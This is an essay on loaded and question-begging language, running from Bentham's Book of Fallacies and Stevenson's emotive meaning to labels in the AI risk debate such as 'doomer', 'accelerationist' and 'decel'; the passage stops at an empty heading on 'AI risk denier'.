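# Loaded language: names that assume what is in dispute, in argument generally and in debates about AI

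## Bentham's account of question-begging names

Loaded language describes a thing while also expressing approval or disapproval of it. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can both describe someone who spends little, but most listeners will think better of the thrifty person. Such words are often harmless. They cause trouble when the approval or disapproval is itself in dispute, because a speaker can then settle the dispute by choosing a word instead of giving an argument. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism (roughly, the view that acts and laws are right so far as they promote happiness), called words used this way "question-begging appellatives". People who argue about artificial intelligence now do the same with names such as "doomer", for a person who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

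In an argument, a speaker offers premises as reasons to believe a conclusion. A speaker begs the question by assuming in a premise the point that the argument has to prove. Suppose two housemates disagree about whether Tom did wrong when he ate a curry from the shared fridge. One of them says, "Tom did wrong, because he shouldn't have eaten it." Her premise repeats the conclusion in other words, so it gives nobody who doubted the conclusion a reason to believe it. If she says instead, "Tom did wrong, because he stole the curry," she begs the question less obviously, with the verb "stole". To steal is to take wrongfully, and the housemates disagree about whether Tom, who thought that leftovers were common property, took the curry wrongfully.

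Her conclusion follows from her premise, since if Tom stole the curry, he did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a similar example, in which someone calls capital punishment "murder" and infers that it is wrong, before an audience that disputes whether it is murder. The entry classes the fault as epistemic rather than logical. The conclusion follows, but the arguer has given no reason to accept the premise.

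### The Book of Fallacies

Aristotle listed begging the question among the fallacies. In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), Bentham complains that Aristotle overlooked the most effective and least detectable way to do it, which is to use a single word.

*The Book of Fallacies* is mostly about Parliament. According to Singer (2015), in *Bentham's Fallacies, Then and Now*, Bentham began it in 1809 to expose the arguments that politicians used to block reforms, such as the abolition of "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a lord or landowner could in effect choose the member. By 1811 he had sorted his examples, many of them from parliamentary debates, into nearly fifty types, but he was in no hurry to publish. Étienne Dumont brought out an abridged French version in 1816 that left out many of the British examples. Peregrine Bingham, named on the title page only as "a friend",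 edited the English version of 1824. Bingham warns in his preface that this was the most unfinished of all Bentham's manuscripts, that he had done little more than arrange the papers and cut repetition, and that Bentham had no share in preparing them for the press. Philip Schofield's 2015 edition was the first to present the work in Bentham's own order. The chapter on question-begging names is therefore Bentham's in substance, but its place among the other chapters is partly his editors' choice.

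### Three kinds of name

Bentham sorts the names of moral matters by the verdict that comes with them. Neutral names carry none: "desire", "labour", "disposition", "character", "habit". Eulogistic names add approval, as "industry", "honour", "piety", "generosity" and "gratitude" do. Dyslogistic names add disapproval, and his examples are "lust", "avarice", "luxury", "covetousness" and "prodigality". (The clergyman and wit Sydney Smith, in *Fallacies Of Anti-Reformers*, his review of the book, grumbled that Bentham "invents new and alarming expressions".)

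In *A Table of the Springs of Action* (1817), Bentham listed neutral, eulogistic and dyslogistic names for fourteen groups of human motives. The desire for food has the neutral name "hunger" and the dyslogistic name "gluttony", but no proper eulogistic name, only phrases such as "love of the pleasures of the social board". Other motives lack a neutral name. Bentham found no single neutral word for the love of money, for instance. He explained the shortage by the interests of speakers, who rarely mention anyone's motive without wanting the audience to approve or disapprove of it. Because getting rich takes work, the desire for wealth is also called "industry", a eulogistic name for the desire to work, which gives it "a sort of letter of recommendation".

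The shortage of neutral terms applies only to single words. Bentham grants that a speaker can express anything with enough words, so a neutral description is nearly always available to someone willing to use several.

Speakers use the neutral name for a man they care nothing about, the eulogistic name for a member of their own party, and the dyslogistic name for a man they want others to despise. Bentham thinks that nobody needs to learn this habit and that the hard part is unlearning it.

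### How the verdict gets in

A loaded word, in Bentham's phrase, "slips in another proposition". Suppose a minister hands out public money and a supporter calls this "liberality". The supporter has openly stated that the minister gave money away, which is easy to check and probably true. He has also implied that giving it away deserves approval. That claim usually needs proof, and he has offered none.

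Bentham gives two reasons why a question-begging name works better than saying outright that the minister deserves approval. The first is that listeners expect some proof of an open assertion but not of a hidden one. The second, in his notes to *A Table of the Springs of Action*, is that a word gets its good or bad sense because people generally admire or condemn the things it names. A listener who hears the word takes that general opinion as evidence about the case in front of him, even though nobody has examined the case.

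The best worked example in the chapter is "innovation", which in Bentham's day was a term of abuse. A politician wants to defeat a reform. He cannot very well attack it under the name "improvement", since to condemn an improvement sounds like self-contradiction. He calls it an innovation instead. Written out in full, his argument runs:

1. The measure is new.
2. Whatever is new is an innovation.
3. An innovation is a bad thing.
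4. So the measure is bad.

Both sides accept premise 1. Premise 2 is true if "innovation" means simply something new, which was its original sense and is still the one its derivation suggests. Premise 3 is true by definition if the word has its later sense, something new and bad. Neither sense establishes both premises. If "innovation" means only something new, premise 3 amounts to the claim that all new things are bad, and plenty of them are not. If it means something new and bad, premise 2 amounts to the claim that whatever is new is bad, and the politician had to show at least that this new measure is bad. Either way, he has produced no evidence about what the measure would do, whom it would affect, or what it would cost.

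The politician gets away with the name because it is partly accurate. The measure really is new, so nobody can immediately show that he is misusing the word, and a reply requires explaining the word's history. He wants to give his own side, who were already inclined to vote against the measure, a pretext for doing so. Bentham does not expect the reformer to be persuaded.

In telling the story, Bentham himself calls the measure an "improvement", a eulogistic name that begs the question for the reformer just as "innovation" does for his opponent. The neutral word is "change", and the contents page of *The Book of Fallacies* in Schofield's edition lists the example more fairly as "Change and innovation".

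More than a century later, Bertrand Russell offered a quicker test in the form of a mock conjugation: "I am firm. You are obstinate. He is a pig-headed fool." He gave it on the BBC radio programme *The Brains Trust*, on 26 April 1948 according to the quotations site WIST (2004). All three people have refused to change their minds, but the verdict gets worse as the speaker moves away from himself, much as Bentham said it would. Russell had praised Bentham's table in *Marriage and Morals* (1929), in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Viewpoints* (2026), where he also advised anyone who wants to think clearly about ethics to get used to words that convey neither praise nor blame.

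Russell's conjugation can serve as a test: we change the name, keep the fact the same, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the fact alone was not supporting the verdict. The test's weakness is that the two names may describe different facts. Someone who keeps an opinion because the objections are bad differs from someone who has not listened to them, and a speaker can honestly use "firm" and "obstinate" to mark that difference. Russell's joke depends on our assuming that there is no such difference.

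### Two neighbouring devices

The 1824 book next describes two other ways of misleading people with words, which are easy to confuse with question-begging names.

An impostor term hides which thing the speaker is talking about. Bentham says that people use it chiefly to defend what they could not defend under its proper name. Religious persecutors speak of their "zeal", and a man who would hate to be called an adulterer is flattered by a reputation for "gallantry", a word that also covers ordinary courtesy to women. Bentham's long example is the "influence" of the Crown. Ministers may influence a member of Parliament by giving him reasons, which Bentham calls the influence of understanding on understanding and wants left as free as possible. The Crown may also influence a member who holds a paid post from which it can dismiss him. Bentham calls this the influence of will on will, and critics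 call it corruption when it is used on a member of Parliament. By calling the second kind "influence", a defender lends it the respectability of the first. The word itself need not express approval, but a listener may not know what he is being asked to approve, whereas a speaker who calls a bill an "innovation" makes clear which bill he is attacking and assumes without argument that it is bad.

A vague generality is a term that covers both good and bad things, used without saying which is meant. Bentham's main example is "order". A government that kills people for meeting to seek a remedy for abuses has still maintained order, "for the worst order is as truly order as the best", and Rome had order under Nero. Adding "good" barely helps, since "good order" shows only that the speaker approves of it. Vague generalities can also be used against critics, as when someone criticises one bad law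 and its defender replies with a speech on the necessity of law.

These categories overlap more than the chapter headings suggest. "Order" is both a eulogistic name and a vague one. In Schofield's edition, gallantry and the Crown's influence appear among the drafts on a device that Bentham variously called the "Logical-High-flier's", the "Distinction-confounder's" and the "Corruption-cloaker's". These drafts all seem to concern general names that blur a distinction, so the separate chapter on impostor terms looks like an editor's arrangement. It is still useful to distinguish names that assume a judgement from names that hide what they refer to, because the remedies differ. An assumed judgement needs proof, whereas a

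 speaker who has hidden the subject needs to state plainly what it is.

### Where the account strains

Bentham says that the hidden verdict commonly needs proof. In the next sentence he says that where the use of the word is fallacious, the verdict "is not true, and cannot be proved". Assuming a verdict without proof is a different fault from reaching a false one. Tom may really have stolen the curry, and his housemate would still have begged the question by assuming it. Someone could also argue at length and in good faith for a verdict that turns out to be false.

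Part of this follows from Bentham's definition of a fallacy as an argument that people use to deceive, or that will probably deceive, by leading someone to a mistaken opinion. If the verdict is true, it is hard to see what the mistaken opinion would be. The 1817 notes also show that he thought a fixed verdict on a whole class of motives is bound to be wrong some of the time, since the right judgment depends on the balance of pleasure and pain on each occasion. "Innovation is bad" is false as a general rule even if this innovation is bad. But the chapter is about the particular person or act, and this defence fails there. The test is also useless in a live debate, because it requires us to know whether the verdict is true, which is what people are arguing about. It seems better to treat the missing proof as the fault, and falsehood as one reason why the fault matters.

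Near the end of the chapter, Bentham claims that eulogistic names do comparatively little harm while dyslogistic ones do a "prodigious" amount. A few pages earlier, he had argued that "honour" and "glory" are used to excuse wars, and "dignity" to excuse taxing the public to keep officials in style. Read charitably, he is now comparing the words only as causes of hostility. He calls them "passion-kindling", and his evidence is all about quarrels. For example, he notes that Lord Erskine wrote a whole defence of the Whigs because their opponents had called them a "faction". On that measure he is probably right, since praise rarely starts a feud. But the claim is hard to believe as a ranking of overall harm, because a war fought for "glory" does more harm than an insult. Bentham himself warns in his notes of 1817 that eulogistic names hide a motive's bad effects.

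The most awkward charge against Bentham is that he breaks his own rule. He writes that one may substitute "depredation" for "liberality" with public money in perhaps every case. Depredation means plunder, and the word is strongly dyslogistic. His defence is that he argues for it. The money comes from unwilling taxpayers, and the official spends it to buy gratitude, reputation and power for himself, so what would be generosity with his own money is selfishness with theirs. A loaded name does not beg the question when the writer gives reasons for the judgement it carries. But Bentham's reasons do not cover "perhaps every case". Some public gifts do the public more good than they cost, and Singer points out that Bentham himself listed blanket opposition to government spending as a fallacy, because it ignores the good that the spending might do.

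Ross Charnock's *Bentham on rhetoric* (2024) describes *The Book of Fallacies* as rhetorical self-defence by a man who preferred to argue analytically, taking problems apart piece by piece. Charnock suggests that if Bentham believed his proposals kept losing for purely fallacious reasons, his hostility to rhetoric makes sense as a reluctant admission that it was stronger than reason. That would explain why Bentham used "depredation" despite his principles. It does not excuse him, and he could hardly say that it did, because he lists "self-defence against counter-fallacies" among the causes that lead people to utter fallacies. Charnock also reports Bentham's insistence that only the weak-minded and ignorant fall for such arguments. But Bentham's chapter on question-begging names describes a habit into which a man falls "but too naturally of himself", and his own prose supports this.

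## When a loaded word spoils an argument and when it does not

Bentham thought a loaded word conveys approval or disapproval because of people's general opinion of the things it names. A century later, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that people also come to associate the feeling with the word itself.

Stevenson begins by distinguishing two purposes of speaking. People speak descriptively when they want to record or pass on a belief, as in "Hydrogen is the lightest known gas". They speak dynamically when they want to vent a feeling or move someone to act, as when a man cuts himself and says "Damn". The same sentence can serve either purpose. A man who tells his neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be describing how his life is going, or hinting that the neighbour should go home.

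A speaker's purpose changes from one occasion to the next, so Stevenson does not count it as part of what a word means. But a word with a long history of praise or insult acquires a lasting tendency to produce a feeling, and this tendency is its emotive meaning. The part of its meaning that settles which things it applies to is what he later called its descriptive meaning. In his example, a man in company refers to Miss Jones, aged 59, as an "old maid". He may mean no harm, but she will think that he is encouraging the others to despise her. He would have done better to say "elderly spinster", which applies to the same women. (Few women of 59 would now thank him for that either. Emotive meaning comes from a word's history, and the history has continued since 1937.)

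Curtis (2014), reviewing the book *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, recalls a distinction that Stevenson drew later. "War" arouses strong feelings because wars do, whereas "beast" is more insulting than "animal" although both can apply to the same creature. Replacing "beast" with "animal" removes an insult and little else, though few pairs of words differ so purely in feeling. If a speaker replaces "war" with a word that arouses no feeling, the new word will probably hide the fact that there is a war.

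### Changing the description or changing the verdict

Stevenson also described how speakers separate the two kinds of meaning with a persuasive definition, which changes what a loaded word applies to but keeps its emotive meaning. Macagno and Walton (2008), in *Persuasive Definitions*, analyse a dialogue from his 1944 book in which A says that a man lacks culture, citing his limited schooling, rough sentences and obvious literary references. B grants most of this but replies that A is describing "the empty shell of culture". B says that culture in the true sense is imaginative sensitivity and originality, and that the man has plenty of both.

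A and B hardly disagree about what the man is like. B wants him to have the admiration that goes with the word "culture", so B redefines the word to fit him. This works because, as Stevenson observed, a word's emotive meaning can survive a change in the description that gave rise to it.

B may be right that people admire reading too much and originality too little. But B has not argued for this, and has presented a proposal about what to admire as a fact about what "culture" means. Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, allow persuasive definitions as long as the speaker defends the new definition, sticks to it, leaves the other side free to attack it, and does not pass it off as the accepted meaning. B breaks the last condition by claiming to give the word's "true and full sense".

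Redefining a word can also make a criticism harmless. In a textbook dialogue that Macagno and Walton reprint, John tells Mary that she was selfish to cut into the lunch queue. Mary defines "selfish" as acting on one's own desires and says John cannot blame her for that, because everybody always does it. John could dispute her definition at length, or he could accept it and point out that she was still unfair to the people who had been ahead of her.

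A quasi-definition changes a word's emotive meaning but not what the word applies to. At the first Republican presidential debate in August 2015, the moderator confronted Donald Trump with offensive comments he had made about women. He answered that "the big problem this country has is being politically correct", and that neither he nor the country had time for it. Macagno and Walton (2019), in *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation*, treat this as a quasi-definition. "Politically correct" still applied to people who avoid language that might offend, but Trump made it a reproach by repeatedly associating it with wasted time, hypocrisy and cowardice. His answer also let him avoid saying whether he should have made the comments.

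They probably overstate Trump's role in making the phrase derogatory. They say that it was not necessarily derogatory before his campaign, but their bibliography lists a 1990 *New York Times* article called "The rising hegemony of the politically correct", a title that already sounds critical. More likely he strengthened a negative meaning that the phrase had carried for 25 years.

### The argument inside the word

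On Macagno and Walton's analysis, a loaded word packs a small argument, which we can write out and check. Their example is "Bob is a traitor. He betrayed his friends' trust." In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Bob betrayed his friends' trust.
2. Anyone who betrays another's trust is a traitor.
3. So Bob is a traitor.
4. Traitors are bad.
5. So Bob is bad.

The first three steps use the word's descriptive meaning, and the last two make up its emotive meaning. The argument can fail in either part. If Bob has only done badly at school, he does not fit any ordinary definition of a traitor. If his friends were planning to bomb a railway station and he told the police, he did betray their trust, but it no longer follows that he is bad.

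Listeners do not usually go through these steps. In their 2019 paper, Macagno and Walton suggest that emotion leads listeners from the name to a judgement before they have checked anything in between. Curtis objects that loaded words can turn up in almost any pattern of reasoning, so there is no special pattern of emotive argument to study. That seems right, but we can still write the argument out and, if the hidden steps are ordinary premises, test them as we would any others.

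A speaker can hide a premise more deeply by presupposing it, or taking it for granted while saying something else. If a speaker asserts that "legalised gambling is immoral", anyone who disagrees can say so. Macagno and Walton quote a textbook example in which the speaker instead proposes to consider "some disadvantages of the immoral policy of legalized gambling". A listener who replies that the policy has no disadvantages still hasn't challenged the word "immoral".

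They argue that a presupposition counts as granted unless someone challenges it. The listener therefore has to interrupt the discussion to object to a word, and he may look pedantic. But he does not have to prove that gambling is moral. His challenge returns the burden of proof to the speaker, who must show that he was entitled to take the point for granted.

In a broadcast interview, the Reverend Barry Lynn, of the campaign group Americans United, complained that the head of a government department was holding "a daily religious ritual". The interviewer, Matthews, stopped him and said, "OK, ritual--loaded term." Lynn replied, "Oh, sure," and called it a prayer and study session instead, which was enough to make his complaint.

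### Is capital punishment murder?

"Capital punishment is murder, so it is wrong" leaves one premise unstated. In full, the argument is:

1. Capital punishment is murder.
2. Murder is wrong.
3. So capital punishment is wrong.

If "murder" has its legal sense, roughly an unlawful and deliberate killing, then an execution under a valid law is not murder, and premise 1 is false. If it means a wrongful and deliberate killing, premise 2 is true by definition, but nobody can accept premise 1 without already accepting the conclusion. If it means any deliberate killing of a human being, premise 1 is obviously true, but premise 2 condemns all deliberate killing. Supporters of capital punishment reject that premise, and so does anyone who thinks we may kill an attacker in self-defence.

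The argument could still work on somebody. A pacifist who thinks that all deliberate killing is wrong, but who has never considered executions, already accepts premise 2 in its broadest sense and should accept the conclusion. So whether a loaded word begs the question depends on what the listener already accepts, as well as on the word. We can ask three questions about it:

1. Does the description fit?
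2. Do the parties share the verdict on things of that description?
3. Is either of these the point in dispute?

If a loaded word's description or verdict is in dispute, the speaker needs to give reasons for it. Otherwise the word does no harm. Curtis takes nearly the same view, that a loaded word begs the question only when someone with the burden of proof uses it as a substitute for reasons.

Whether a loaded word is fair can therefore depend on when it is used. Macagno and Walton discuss the sentence "This criminal is charged with the most vicious crime known to humanity", said at the trial of a man who has never committed a crime. Calling him a criminal assumes what the court has met to decide. If the court convicts him after a fair trial, a journalist can call him a criminal the next day without begging any question, at least until he appeals. Labels from the AI debate, such as "doomer",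 also need checking for both the description and the judgment they contain.

Before asking whether a description fits, we need to know what the speaker is describing. In another dialogue that Macagno and Walton examine, A wants the law to allow euthanasia and B says that euthanasia is murder. A has in mind a dying patient who asks her doctors to take her off life support. B has in mind a doctor who gives a patient a lethal drug. They could argue about "murder" for a long time without noticing that they mean different acts. If they also disagree about lethal drugs, clearing this up will not end the argument, but they will then be arguing about the same act.

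When the parties do not share the verdict, more facts will not always help. Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, where each person wants to change what the other favours. Two people may disagree about capital punishment because they disagree about whether it deters murderers, and then evidence could bring them together. But they may agree about all its effects and still disagree about whether killers deserve to die. Stevenson thought that no rational method could settle such a dispute, only persuasion. Many philosophers reject that view, but even on Stevenson's account, someone who calls executions "murder" is trying to change the other person's attitude without giving evidence.

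### When the neutral word misleads

Curtis comes close to saying that a careful speaker should avoid loaded words altogether. He thinks emotive language treats adults like children or animals to be manipulated, even when the feelings are justified, though he makes an exception for emergencies.

Mild and neutral words can mislead as badly as emotive ones. Macagno and Walton quote George Orwell's 1946 complaint that officials used the word "pacification" for bombing defenceless villages, driving out the inhabitants and machine-gunning the cattle. They also borrow the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa's example of an observer who watches someone cut down a tree and reports that "a cylindrical organic object" is being rotated from a vertical to a horizontal position. The report is true and contains no praise or blame, but a reader would not learn from it that anyone had cut down a tree.

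Macagno and Walton explain part of the problem with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners expect a speaker to be as informative as the occasion requires. If I say that Paul ate some of the chocolates, you will assume that he left some. In the same way, a writer who reports that a government "eliminated unreliable elements" when it shot people can mislead readers without stating anything false, because they may assume that a straightforward report would have mentioned any shooting.

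Some loaded words are also accurate. If guards hold a prisoner's head under water until he confesses, "torture" condemns what they did and is also the best short description of it. "Robust questioning" is milder but omits the violence. "Cruel" also describes as well as condemns, because it means that someone caused suffering and either did not care or enjoyed it. A rule against such words would favour the people who had done the worst things, because accurate accounts of their actions would break it most often.

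This is a good objection to banning loaded words, but it does not justify using them without support. A loaded word is fair as a conclusion when the speaker has stated the grounds for it, but faulty as an unargued premise when the other side disputes those grounds. "They held his head under water until he confessed, and that is torture" gives the listener a claim he can check. "These torturers belong in prison", said to someone who doubts that the guards touched the prisoner, assumes what he doubts and gives him nothing to check.

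Macagno and Walton hold that loaded words are often reasonable and even necessary in arguments about values, provided that they remain open to challenge. This works well enough in conversation, where a speaker can say "torture" and explain if someone objects. A reader cannot interrupt an article, and nobody can give reasons for every word, so the author has to guess which words readers would dispute and give reasons for those in advance.

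### The noncentral fallacy

An argument can be bad even when the loaded word is accurate and everyone condemns the typical things it describes. The arguer puts something into a category whose typical members provoke a strong reaction, then applies that reaction to it even though it is atypical. In 2012 the American blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain on the discussion site LessWrong, nominated this as the worst argument in the world and called it the noncentral fallacy.

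One of his examples is the claim that Martin Luther King was a criminal. King did break laws, so the description fits. But *The Central Fallacy*, a later post on the same subject, points out that "criminal" makes people think of someone like Al Capone, who lies, cheats and steals for his own benefit. King broke the law to protest segregation, so the usual reasons for thinking badly of criminals do not apply to him.

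"Capital punishment is murder" is also on Alexander's list. A typical murderer kills someone who has done nothing to deserve it and leaves the neighbours afraid that they will be next. An execution usually does neither, although courts do sometimes condemn innocent people. Other objections to murder do apply to executions, since the condemned man may want to live and his family will grieve for him. So the parties need to agree that murder is wrong for reasons that also apply to executions.

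One commenter on Yvain's post objected that some people think murder wrong simply because it is murder, whatever harm it does, and that for them "execution is murder" is not a bad argument. Another replied that the acts people supposedly dislike arbitrarily are nearly always ones that are often harmful, which is suspicious. The reply suggests that harm explains much of our dislike of murder, but it does not show that nobody holds the prohibition as a basic principle. Someone who holds that principle and counts executions as murder can consistently condemn them on that ground, but cannot expect the argument to persuade anyone who does not share the principle.

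It is also easy to use the fallacy's name to avoid an argument. *Defending the Non-Central Fallacy*, a reply to Alexander, insists that a critic must show both that an argument fits the pattern and that it stops being convincing once set out that way. Alexander's list also includes "taxation is theft". A libertarian can admit that taxation is an unusual kind of theft and reply that theft is wrong because the thief takes people's property without their consent, as the tax collector does. The critic then has to argue that something else makes theft wrong, or that people have no right to their income before tax. They are then arguing about property and consent, which is what they originally disagreed about.

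### Does the wording change anyone's mind?

Curtis notes that writers on argument assume loaded words persuade people, but the effect might be small, or the words might put an audience off. Advertisers say that emotive language works, but they have a financial interest in saying so. Curtis leaves the question to experimental psychology.

The best-known evidence comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Since the mid-1980s, its interviewers have asked one randomly chosen part of the sample whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and another part the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, when they interviewed about 1,500 people a year, between a fifth and a quarter of those asked about welfare said that the country spent too little, compared with more than six in ten of those asked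 about assistance to the poor.

We cannot put all of that enormous gap down to emotive meaning, because the two phrases describe slightly different things. To many Americans, "welfare" means particular government programmes, especially cash payments. "Assistance to the poor" could also include food, medical care or job training. Someone who thinks that the cash programmes waste money and that poor people need more help can give both answers without contradicting himself. Tom W. Smith, who ran the survey, concluded in 1987 that "welfare" also brought to mind waste and bureaucracy in a way that "the poor" did not. Some of that is feeling, but some is a belief about how the programmes work, and that belief may be true or false.

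Markus Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested different names for systems that make or support decisions. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they found that the term affected how people perceived a system, such as how complex they thought it was, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it. Here too, the name may have changed the description. People may reasonably picture something that learns from data when they read "artificial intelligence" and a list of fixed rules when they read "computer program". If they trust the two systems differently, they may be responding to what they think each system does.

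To isolate the emotive effect of a name, an experimenter would have to tell both groups exactly what the programme pays for, or what the system does, and change only the name. If people who believed the same facts still answered differently, it would be much harder to explain the difference by what each name describes.

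## Names for people: "doomer", "accelerationist" and "decel"

That experiment would be hard to run on "doomer" because the people who use the word disagree about what it describes. Some of the disagreement comes from the word's history.

### From peak oil to AI

By 2008, people who expected world oil production to peak and society to collapse soon afterwards were using "doomer" on their internet forums, often to describe themselves. Not all of them were gloomy. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, told his fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude".

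In 2018 users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". He belonged to a set of mocking figures with names modelled on "boomer". Over the next two years the word spread to people who thought it was too late to avert a climate catastrophe, and some of them called themselves doomers. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that this outlook led to the same inaction as climate denial. Noahpinion's blog post *Don't be a doomer* lists the subculture's main subjects as Covid, climate change, environmental destruction and capitalism, with no mention of AI.

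By then "doomer" meant someone who thought that collapse was coming and had given up. People who worry about AI sometimes expect collapse too, but they have not given up. They sign open letters, lobby governments and found research institutes, and their critics mostly complain that they do too much of this.

### Three views under one name

Some people think that AI might cause human extinction and that the chance is high enough to act on. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He was less worried than its founder and did not know how worried he ought to be, but he wanted more people to think about the risk because so much was at stake. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight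 million lives (a thousandth of the world's population) in expectation.

Others think extinction is very likely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about AI for two decades. They write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

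A third view concerns policy: that governments or companies should stop developing the most advanced AI.

Someone who thinks extinction very likely will normally think it worth acting on, but most other inferences from one of these views to another fail. Gowers wants action without thinking extinction likely. A person who puts the risk at 5% may want a halt because a one-in-twenty chance of losing everybody is too great a risk, while someone who puts it at 50% may oppose a halt in his own country if he expects a more reckless country to carry on. Even people who favour stopping disagree about how. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but opposes SURA, a strategy of urging people to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

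The word "doomer" invites these bad inferences in the way that "innovation" did in Bentham's example. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has put the risk at 10 to 20%. A critic might argue:

1. Christiano thinks that AI could well kill everyone.
2. Anyone who thinks that is a doomer.
3. Doomers think that we are all going to die.
4. So Christiano thinks that we are all going to die.

Premise 2 requires a weak sense of "doomer", and premise 3 requires a strong one. Christiano's estimate implies that survival is at least four times as likely as extinction.

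His estimate comes from a list in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Alexander, 2023), which covers only people who were already concerned. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, seemed to be above 90%. A cut-off at 10% would not pick out a fringe either. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

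### Should people stop saying "doomer"?

One contributor to LessWrong, where many of the people whom critics call doomers write, gave several reasons to drop the word. The main one is that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "Given the evidence, I think AI will probably go badly" can easily revise that belief, but saying "I am a doomer" puts him on a team and creates an opposing team of non-doomers. People then defend their side when they should be looking at the evidence. The name is also used mostly by outsiders, and many who use it mean it as an insult. Finally, it is ambiguous. The contributor had assumed that a doomer put the probability of catastrophe at 80% or more, but people he asked at a party meant different things by the word.

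The contributor proposed using a literal description, such as "people who assign 80% or more to doom", or at least a milder name, such as "AI pessimist". The contributor thought the description's greater length might be an advantage, because it discourages people from discussing each other instead of the arguments.

Some readers replied that they knew people who used "doomer" without scorn. It was common at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for work on AI risk. People there used it for a real cluster of views, of which pessimism was only one. "AI pessimist" would not work as a replacement, because it also covers critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are critical of both AI and talk about extinction.

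The cluster of opinions is probably real, so if we know only one of a stranger's opinions, we can make a reasonable guess at the others. But the guess is useless once the person has told us what he thinks. The name can also make the group look more united than it is. When Ben Landau Taylor criticised the group's strategy in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one reader objected to the idea of a single doomer movement.

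Another commenter made the best case for keeping "doomer". He argued that the people it refers to spend tens of millions of dollars a year promoting a political programme, so others will need a name for them. They had told him that "AI safety" was no longer accurate and that "doomer" was rude. He preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one, but would happily switch if they agreed on a name for themselves.

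This is a fair demand if he wants to discuss a movement. But someone describing one person's estimate doesn't need a name, since "she puts the risk at 15%" is short enough. Needing a name for one's opponents also doesn't justify treating the name as a reason to think them wrong.

People can also reclaim an insult by using it for themselves until it stops hurting, which is a kind of quasi-definition. The LessWrong contributor cited "Rats", short for "rationalists", which may have begun as an insult and now bothers hardly anyone. Reclaiming "doomer" would remove the scorn, but people would still disagree about whom it covers, and those who used it for themselves would still have a side to defend.

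### From "accelerationist" to "decel"

Reclaiming worked much better for "accelerationist". The critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" in 2010 for theorists who thought the way out of capitalism was to speed it up. He named the idea "in a critical vein", according to *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, but within a few years its supporters were publishing manifestos under the name. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) reports that the left-wing movement has since nearly vanished, and that the name survives among violent far-right groups, who want to accelerate social conflict, and in the technology business.

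The business version dates from May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several of his peers replied by asking what it was. An early answer, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, calls capitalism a form of intelligence and says the free market should find the uses of each new technology, whereas Noys's accelerationists had wanted to get past capitalism. This second change was closer to a persuasive definition, since Jezos took a name that people already used with pride and applied it to nearly the opposite politics.

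"Effective" echoes effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many of the people worried about AI. Jezos did not mean the echo as a compliment, and in an online conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalls that he and his friends bonded while "ripping on EAs and AI safety, and the hallmonitor complex". The *Notes* argue against "AGI alarmists", people who warn about artificial general intelligence, and favor the market over "fear-mongering". Calling someone an alarmist assumes that their alarm is false or exaggerated, which is what the two sides disagree about.

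The movement's praise for itself needs as much checking as its insults. The *Notes* say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", and that this will favours civilisations that capture more energy. A reader replied with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if physics favours some outcome, it does not follow that we should help bring it about.

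"Decel" is the accelerationist movement's name for its opponents. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel* calls it derogatory slang, short for "decelerationist", for someone who wants to slow technological progress. It concedes that most decels would not describe themselves that way, but says that their attitudes have that effect. Someone who wants a month of safety tests before a company releases a model may delay the release without wanting delay, yet "decel" makes delay sound like her aim. The ending also recalls "incel", an abbreviation of "involuntarily celibate" and a common online insult. Studio Dirt lists "safetycels" alongside "decels", which suggests that the ending is used for its echo of "incel", since "safetycel" does not abbreviate a longer word as "decel" does.

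By July 2024, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) had defined a decel as someone who thinks that AI and other technologies are developing fast enough to cause very serious problems and that people should deliberately slow them down. The definition doesn't mention that the word is used as an insult. The example, from the news site TechCrunch, is about Elon Musk and others who had called for a pause on the most powerful systems, and it adds that decels still want to build AI, only more carefully.

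The investor Marc Andreessen named Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism in a 2023 manifesto. Much of the tech industry, where "decel" had become a popular insult, went on to support Donald Trump. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later applied the word to him.

### "AI risk denier"

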